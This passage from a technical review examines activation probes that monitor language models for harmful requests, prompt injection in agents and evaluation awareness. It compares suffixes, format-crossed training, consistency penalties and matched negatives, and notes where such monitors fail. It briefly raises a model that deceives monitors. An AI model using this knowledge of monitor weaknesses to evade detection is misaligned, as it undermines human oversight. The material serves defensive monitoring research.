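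The suffix also helped on held-out datasets, but the probe still missed more than half of the malicious prompts there. Its accuracy was similar to that of the pooled probes (79.8% to 82.1%). The suffix did not protect against typing errors as well as it had in cross-validation. Errors lowered average TPR by 4.5 points with the suffix and 3.5 without it, although the suffix probe still caught more malicious prompts both with and without errors.

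The time the suffix adds depends on how many requests the server processes together. On an A100 processor, it added less than 4 milliseconds for a single request. With 32 requests together, it added 71 milliseconds (35%) to a 201-millisecond pass over short prompts, and 135 milliseconds (3%) to a 4,152-millisecond pass over prompts of about 1,530 tokens. The suffix also needs 3.75 MB of cache per request while the probe reads.

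Ichmoukhamedov and Martens tested a closing phrase on truth probes rather than harm probes. The phrase asked the model to look for truths and lies in the conversation. With it, the probes transferred much better from short conversations to longer ones in which the relevant statement came earlier, but slightly worse between some of the short formats. A phrase asking the model to count letters also improved transfer to the longer conversations, but by less, so some of the benefit came from giving every conversation the same ending and some from directing the model's attention to truth.

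### What the suffix should ask

Tillman and Mossing studied question suffixes earlier than either of the harm-probe papers that use them. They call the method *prompted probing* and credit the idea to Linear Artificial Tomography, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. They added a question after each text, such as whether the text contained violence, and read GPT-4o's activation at the end of the prompt. They tested the method for violence and harassment on 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand, and also for factual errors and the sentiment of film reviews.

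The question helped the probes most when they had few labelled examples. Naming the category both before and after the text worked only slightly better than naming it afterwards. Putting the question at the end also takes much less compute when there are several categories, because the model can process the text once for all of them. For ten categories, a 1,000-token conversation and 30-token suffixes, the model would process about 1,300 extra tokens, compared with more than 10,000 if each category needed its own opening.

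Results were mixed when the test data differed from the training data. Prompted probes generalised relatively well from English to other languages. The methods differed less when the shift was between single messages and longer conversations, which is the shift closest to a change of format. Tillman and Mossing also warn that a question about monitoring could trigger deceptive behaviour in a model that had learned to help unsafe outputs pass monitoring. A probe that adds no text avoids this risk.

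*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) tests which part of the suffix produces the benefit. It compares suffixes on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3.5-9B, using 13 datasets, nine of which contain malicious prompts. One suffix told the model to read the message carefully. Another asked it to classify the message as "A" or "B", without explaining either label, and a third asked it to choose between "malicious" and "benign". The table gives the average change in points, compared with no suffix, on datasets left out of training.

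| Suffix | Llama AUC | Gemma AUC | Qwen AUC | Llama TPR at 1% FPR | Gemma TPR at 1% FPR | Qwen TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.8 | −9.1 | +17.3 | +4.7 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +2.7 | +1.2 | −8.4 | +17.6 | +4.2 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +3.2 | +0.6 | +19.6 | +24.2 | +4.5 |

For ranking prompts, the meaningless labels worked about as well as the named ones on Llama and Gemma. David and Fomin conclude that asking the model to classify matters more than stating the criterion. That explanation is incomplete, because asking Llama to classify by length lowered its AUC by 1.6 points. Gains on Qwen were small, partly because its probe already ranked prompts well in most datasets.

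At a low false positive rate, the named labels raised Llama's average TPR from about 31% to 51%. On HarmBench, the A/B suffix raised Llama's AUC from 80.9 to 90.0 but lowered TPR at 1% FPR from 24.2% to 4.5%. An operator who chose the suffix by AUC alone could miss many more harmful requests.

Averages can also hide failures on individual datasets. The suffix with the instruction to read carefully raised Llama's AUC on Deepset by almost 9 points, but reduced it from 83 to 63 on Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password. It also lowered average TPR on Llama, whereas the neutral suffix in the typing-error study raised it. The two experiments used different wording, datasets and benign prompts for setting the threshold, so it isn't clear which difference matters. An operator should test the exact suffix on each kind of traffic before relying on it.

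The AUC gains could come from a smaller offset between datasets as well as from better separation. David and Fomin rank each dataset's malicious prompts against one benign pool drawn from several sources, so a suffix that brings the sources' scores onto the same scale can raise AUC. In their Gemma tests, harm directions from different sources had an average cosine of 0.18 without a suffix and 0.90 with a classification suffix. With the suffix, a direction taken from some sources also worked much better on the others. This doesn't explain Llama's slightly larger gain, because a direction taken from some sources already transferred well on Llama without a suffix.

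David and Fomin also tested four kinds of pooled probes at two layers in each of the three models, and a suffix improved AUC in 110 of 120 comparisons. However, the classification request mattered less with pooling. For the probe that takes maximum scores at Gemma's later layer, AUC rose from 90.8 to 95.3 with an unrelated fact about the ocean and to 95.4 with the malicious-or-benign suffix. Most of that gain must have come from something other than asking the model to classify.

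Both studies of fixed suffixes for malicious prompts come from Zenity, a security company, and share two authors. Neither study varies the operator's system prompt while keeping the request the same. David and Fomin say that their benchmarks consist of chat-style inputs and that any benefit for tool transcripts, tables or code is conjecture.

System prompts are a harder test for the suffix than typing errors, whose effects fade with distance, because every suffix token can attend directly to the system prompt, however far back it is. A suffix that asks whether the request is malicious or benign might even direct more attention to an operator's rules about hacking or violence. To test whether the suffix reduces the shift in scores that system prompts cause, researchers could score the same requests under many system prompts, with one probe at the end-of-turn marker and another at the end of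 the suffix.

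## Training on the same request in many formats

Putting every training request, harmful or benign, into every format gives each format the same mix of harmful and benign requests, so format no longer predicts the label. Changing the threshold or the reading position does not change the training examples, so a probe can still learn any format cue they contain.

The toy probe trained on two sources put twice as much weight on format as on harm. If half of each class appears in each format, the format input averages 2 for both classes, so its best weight is zero. The AUC within either format then rises from 0.736 to 0.921.

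Training on crossed data can also make a probe cancel a shift. Suppose the second format adds 1 to the harm input as well as 4 to the format input. The score of a probe that used only the harm input would shift by 1, half the gap of 2 between harmful and benign requests. A least-squares fit to the crossed data weights harm and format in the ratio 5 to −1. Changing the format then moves the score by 5 × 1 − 1 × 4 = 1, which is a tenth of the new gap of 10 between harmful and benign requests.

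### Building and splitting a crossed set

Suppose a developer has 200 harmful and 200 benign requests and puts each into 10 formats. These might be the plain chat template, three operator system prompts, two pasted documents, two pieces of code and two tool results. The set now has 4,000 examples but only 400 independent requests, and ten copies of a question about picking locks provide little more information about harm than one.

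The same applies to measurement. If a probe catches 75% of 200 harmful requests, the 95% confidence interval is about ±6 points. Treating the 2,000 harmful copies, ten per request, as independent would shrink it to about ±2 points, which is far too narrow if the probe tends to catch or miss a request's copies together. The false positive rate is even less certain. At 1%, the probe flags 20 of the 2,000 benign copies, and those could be just two requests in all ten formats.

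All copies of a request have to stay in the same split. If the developer assigned 80% of the copies to training at random, almost every test copy would have another copy of the same request in training, and the probe could score well by memorising requests. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026), which trains safety classifiers on a model's attention patterns, keeps the prose and poetry versions of each prompt in the same fold.

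The developer should also hold out whole formats. The table shows how many examples each part has when the developer holds out a fifth of the requests and two of the formats.

| | Eight training formats | Two held-out formats |
|---|---|---|
| 320 training requests | 2,560, used for training | 640 |
| 80 held-out requests | 640 | 160 |

The 160 examples at the bottom right are used to estimate performance on new requests in an unfamiliar format. The 640 examples to their left contain the same requests, so comparing the two sets shows how much the new format lowers performance. Rotating through five groups of requests and five pairs of formats takes 25 fits. Each of the 4,000 copies is then scored once, by a probe trained without that copy's request or format.

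Similar formats should be held out together, because the third system prompt may be an easy test if the other two remain in training. Fomin found a similar problem with datasets. His probe caught far fewer direct harmful requests when he left out both datasets of such requests than when he left out one at a time.

### A penalty for inconsistent scores

Crossed data removes the reason to use format, but a developer can also penalise the probe directly when two copies of a request get different scores:

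loss = classification loss + λ(s₁ − s₂)²

Here s₁ and s₂ are the scores of the same request in two formats, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a linear probe, s₁ − s₂ equals w·d, where d is the difference between the two activations. The penalty therefore reduces the probe's weight along the directions in which changing the format moves the activations. With more than two formats, the developer can penalise the variance of the scores. *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* (2017) proposed this kind of penalty for examples that share both a label and an identity.

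The penalty can be computed without knowing whether a request is harmful, as long as the correct verdict is the same in both formats. A developer could therefore add unlabelled requests from live traffic to the training data, which would help when labels are scarce.

If λ is too large, the probe scores requests more consistently across formats but detects harm less well. Formats shift different requests in different directions, and w can't be perpendicular to all of these shifts without losing much of the harm signal. As λ grows without bound, every weight goes to zero and every request gets the same score, so the probe can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. If a format instead shifted every request in the same direction, a very large λ would turn w until it was perpendicular to that shift, which has the same effect as deleting the format direction.

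A small penalty can also be misleading, because halving all the weights cuts it to a quarter but leaves the ranking of requests unchanged. The useful measure is the difference between the copies' scores relative to the gap between harmful and benign scores. The developer should choose λ by its results on held-out formats.

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, show how a consistency target can go wrong in text guard models. They had a language model paraphrase replies, then trained six guard models, without harm labels, to give all the paraphrases of a reply the same safety score. When the target was the average score of the paraphrases, verdicts rarely changed from one paraphrase to another, but mainly because training pushed scores towards "safe". Some models no longer confidently rated any reply unsafe. Accuracy on a separate benchmark fell by about 1% in relative terms.

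A more cautious target, which depends on how the scores are skewed, worked better. For the larger Llama Guard 3 model, the average rate at which paraphrases reversed the verdict fell from 44.5% to 24.7%, and benchmark accuracy rose from 72.5% to 74.5%.

Pinneri and Louizos's results were mixed for styles absent from training, such as legalese and pirate talk, although they conclude that the gains generalise. Among replies that Llama Guard 3 had confidently rated unsafe, reversals fell from 58.3% to 37.0%, but among those it had confidently rated safe, they rose from 6.5% to 10.0%. For Granite Guardian, reversals among replies confidently rated safe rose from 18.9% to 26.9%.

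Developers can also train the language model instead of the probe. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes training a model to produce the same activations for a prompt inside a wrapper as for the clean prompt. The researchers gave this loss a weight of only 0.0001, partly because its gradients, even when small, can greatly change the model's behaviour. Training a probe avoids this risk because it leaves the model's replies unchanged.

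### The evaluation-awareness experiment

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* compares ordinary and crossed training most directly. Its probes detect whether a prompt comes from an evaluation or from ordinary use, so the results may not carry over to harm probes. Devbunova crossed that distinction with format, with linear probes that read the last token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The standard probe was trained on only two of the four combinations of format and purpose. Its benchmark questions were all evaluations, and its casual user messages were all deployment prompts. Both sets had 1,076 prompts of similar length. For the third set, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote user messages as benchmark questions, for instance by adding four answer options. The fourth set used opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark, as casual-looking evaluation prompts. The paired probe was trained on all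 four sets. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

| Prompts | True context | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Opening lines from MuTual | Evaluation | Casual | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User messages from ShareGPT | Deployment | Casual | 0.0 | 0.0 |
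| ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe's classifications followed format almost perfectly. Tone had little effect: when DeepSeek rewrote the user messages in an academic style but left them free-form, the probe classified about 0% of them as evaluation. Paired training cut the error on rewritten messages from 94.5% to 7.2% at this layer, and to between 4.8% and 7.2% across the five layers reported.

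The activations therefore contain information that separates the four sets correctly, and the standard training data gave the probe no reason to use it. But the experiment doesn't establish that the paired probe detects evaluation itself, for three reasons:

- The evaluation prompts were not truly crossed. The MuTual lines are different texts from the benchmark questions, so the probe could classify them correctly by recognising lines of dialogue.
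- DeepSeek rewrote the deployment prompts but not the original benchmark questions. Within the benchmark format, traces of its writing style could therefore reveal the label.
- Both formats appeared in the paired probe's training data, and the test was an ordinary 80/20 split. The paper doesn't mention keeping a message and its rewritten version on the same side, so the 7.2% is not an error rate for an unfamiliar format.

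A harm-probe version could avoid the first two problems by having the same model rewrite every harmful and benign request into every format. Avoiding the third would require the split described above.

### Training on typing errors

For malicious prompts, the closest test of varied training data used typing errors. David and colleagues retrained their single-position probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with random errors near the end of every training message. Each of four kinds of error had a 50% chance of appearing, and every message received at least one. They then tested the probe on a fixed combination of five errors.

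The new training raised TPR at 1% FPR on the mistyped messages from 85.4% to 93.8%, recovering about 70% of the loss. On clean messages, TPR was 97.5%, about the same as before, even though every training message contained an error. The table shows the retrained probe's results for each edit.

| Test messages | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|
| No errors | 97.5% |
| Question mark changed to a full stop | 98.0% |
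| Question mark changed to a slash | 96.6% |
| Mistyped letter in the last word | 95.7% |
| Final full stop added or removed | 95.5% |
| Capital letter just before punctuation | 95.5% |
| Full stop changed to a slash | 93.8% |
| Fixed combination of five errors | 93.8% |

Changing one full stop to a slash lowered the probe's performance as much as the whole combination of errors did, even though the training data included that edit. Training on a format therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe that reads one token will handle it. The fixed suffix did better on the same combination. David and colleagues didn't test the retrained probe on held-out datasets, where they expect it to recover less.

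Their method also differs from full crossing because it gave each message one random combination of errors instead of making a copy with every combination. This breaks the link between format and label, as long as the choice of format doesn't depend on the label. With 4,000 labelled requests, putting each in one random format should usually be better than putting 400 requests in ten formats each, since it gives ten times as many independent examples of harm. Full crossing makes more sense when labels are expensive, and it provides the pairs needed for the consistency penalty.

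### Matched examples for prompt injection

Kale and Vishwanath (2026) report the most thorough test of format-matched training data in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. Their probes detect whether an agent has just read text containing an attacker's instruction. They used six open models, with about 8 to 31 billion parameters, in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, office, Slack and travel applications.

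In the standard training data, the negative examples are other moments from attacked runs, so they come at different points in the conversation from the positive examples. A classifier that used only the position and lengths of the texts had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98 on the standard test. When the negative examples were instead the same moments without the injection, its AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75.

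Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of matched negatives. A *clean twin* is the same moment in a run without the attack. A *look-alike* keeps the attack's formatting, including a message supposedly signed by the user, but replaces the attacker's request with a harmless notice, such as a change to a meeting time. The table gives the median percentage of harmless cases flagged at the default threshold, on new tasks in applications from the training data.

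| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57 | 96 | 85 |
| Plus clean moments from other positions | 45 | 94 | 80 |
| Plus clean twins | 22 | 89 | 50 |
| Plus look-alikes | 37 | 12 | 42 |
| Plus clean twins and look-alikes | 16 | 9 | 26 |

Each addition mainly fixed the cue it was designed for. Clean twins barely helped with look-alikes. The same number of clean examples from other positions did much less than the twins, so adding more benign data would have been a poor substitute for matching. For a harm probe, the equivalent of a look-alike would be a harmless request inside a jailbreak wrapper.

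The gains are smaller when the threshold is stricter. With a threshold that flagged 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, the final probe caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had succeeded against the agent, compared with 91% for the same classifier trained on the standard data. The benefit was clearer for false alarms on look-alikes, which fell from 44% to 2%.

### Results on formats outside the training set

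Kale and Vishwanath's training look-alikes all used one attack template. When the researchers put harmless notices into two other templates, the final probe flagged 49% of them, compared with 11% in the look-alikes' template. In applications absent from training, it flagged 21% in the other templates and 10% in the look-alikes' template. Some of the benefit carried over, since the same classifier with standard training flagged 92% of the notices in the other templates, and 69% in the absent applications. But the two templates had appeared in training only in attacks, so this tested a remaining confound rather than a completely new format.

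The new applications are a better test of unfamiliar surroundings, because their tools, data and tasks were all absent from training. On these applications, the final probe flagged only 6% of clean twins, compared with 70% for a probe trained with the earlier standard method, but it also caught only 58% of plain-text attacks, compared with 95%. Its scores were lower overall, but it still ranked plain-text attacks above their twins better than the standard probe did, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.78. With a threshold set on each new application's own traffic, the standard probe caught more successful attacks, 87% against 74%. Matched training therefore isn't always better for an operator who can set such a threshold.

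Probes trained on six attack templates detected 51–81% of plain-text attacks in new applications, depending on the model, compared with 30–55% for probes trained on one template. But they also raised more false alarms on clean twins in all six models, and AUC for attacks in the original template didn't improve in any of them. Part of the gain may therefore come from an upward shift in scores.

Nobody appears to have published a test that trains a harm probe on the same requests under varied system prompts, chat templates or tool results, then tests it on a format left out of training. The closest result is from *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), which uses probes on a model's reasoning to predict whether its reply will be harmful. Probes trained on examples from harm datasets inserted into templates did nearly as well as those trained on the model's own messages. This suggests a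 developer may not need real transcripts for every format, but the comparison doesn't vary the system prompt or tool results around a fixed request.

### How many formats are enough

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) offers some guidance on whether to add more formats or more examples of each. One of its probes, on Gemma-3-27B, detects replies that could lead to someone's injury. The four kinds of test data differed in content as well as format.

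A probe trained on one kind of example typically made half its eventual improvement in AUC with about seven generated examples. A probe trained on a mixture of the four kinds needed about twice as many to make half its improvement on any one kind. It would have needed about four times as many if the kinds had nothing in common, so examples of one kind evidently helped with the others. Probes trained without one of the kinds still made 90% of the improvement on generated data, but 76% on real data. Probes that check whether a reply follows the user's instructions needed about five times as many examples with the mixture, because examples of one kind helped less with the others.

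A developer can run a similar test before deployment by training a probe on one format and measuring its AUC on the others. If AUC stays high when the probe moves from one format to another, adding more formats like those two will probably help little. These learning curves measure AUC, though, and a probe may need many more examples to perform well at a 1% false positive rate.

### Labels, generated text and storage

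A request's correct label can change when the request is copied into a new format. For example, if a system prompt says that the users are hospital pharmacists, a person needs to relabel the requests that this affects. Keeping the old labels would train the probe to ignore relevant context, and the consistency penalty would make this worse.

Pairs with different verdicts can have a penalty of their own. *PACT* (2026) describes a loss for models that choose between several decisions. For a harm probe, it becomes

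loss = log(1 + exp(m − (s_harmful − s_benign)))

where m is the gap that the developer wants between the two scores. Suppose one copy of the router question says that the router belongs to a neighbour who is away, and the other says that it belongs to the customer. With m = 2, the loss is 2.13 if both copies get the same score and 0.31 if the neighbour's version scores 3 points higher. Because the loss depends only on the difference, the probe can't reduce it by treating all questions about routers as suspicious.

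Generated system prompts and tool results introduce their own patterns. In the evaluation-awareness experiment, DeepSeek accidentally filled in answers in some rewritten prompts. Before Devbunova removed them, the standard probe classified 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation. Afterwards, it classified 94–95% that way. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), a human review found that some generated spam messages were very similar.

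If harmful and benign requests share the same generated system prompts, regularities in those prompts can't predict the label, but the probe may still work only on prompts written in that style. There is a greater risk when a model writes a separate tool result for each request, because it may, for example, write vaguer results for harmful requests, which the probe could use to predict the label. Reusing each result with both harmful and benign requests avoids this, although some combinations will be unnatural.

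Training on long formats also takes a lot of storage. At 4,096 numbers per token and two bytes per number, storing one token's activation for each of the 4,000 examples takes about 33 MB per layer. A pooled probe uses the activations of every token, so examples of 3,000 tokens each take about 98 GB per layer. A single prompt of 900,000 tokens, the length that made training so resource-intensive for Kramár and colleagues, would take 7.4 GB per layer.

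The model can process a system prompt or pasted document once and reuse the cache for all 400 requests, but only if that text comes before the request. Otherwise, the model has to process the text again for each request.
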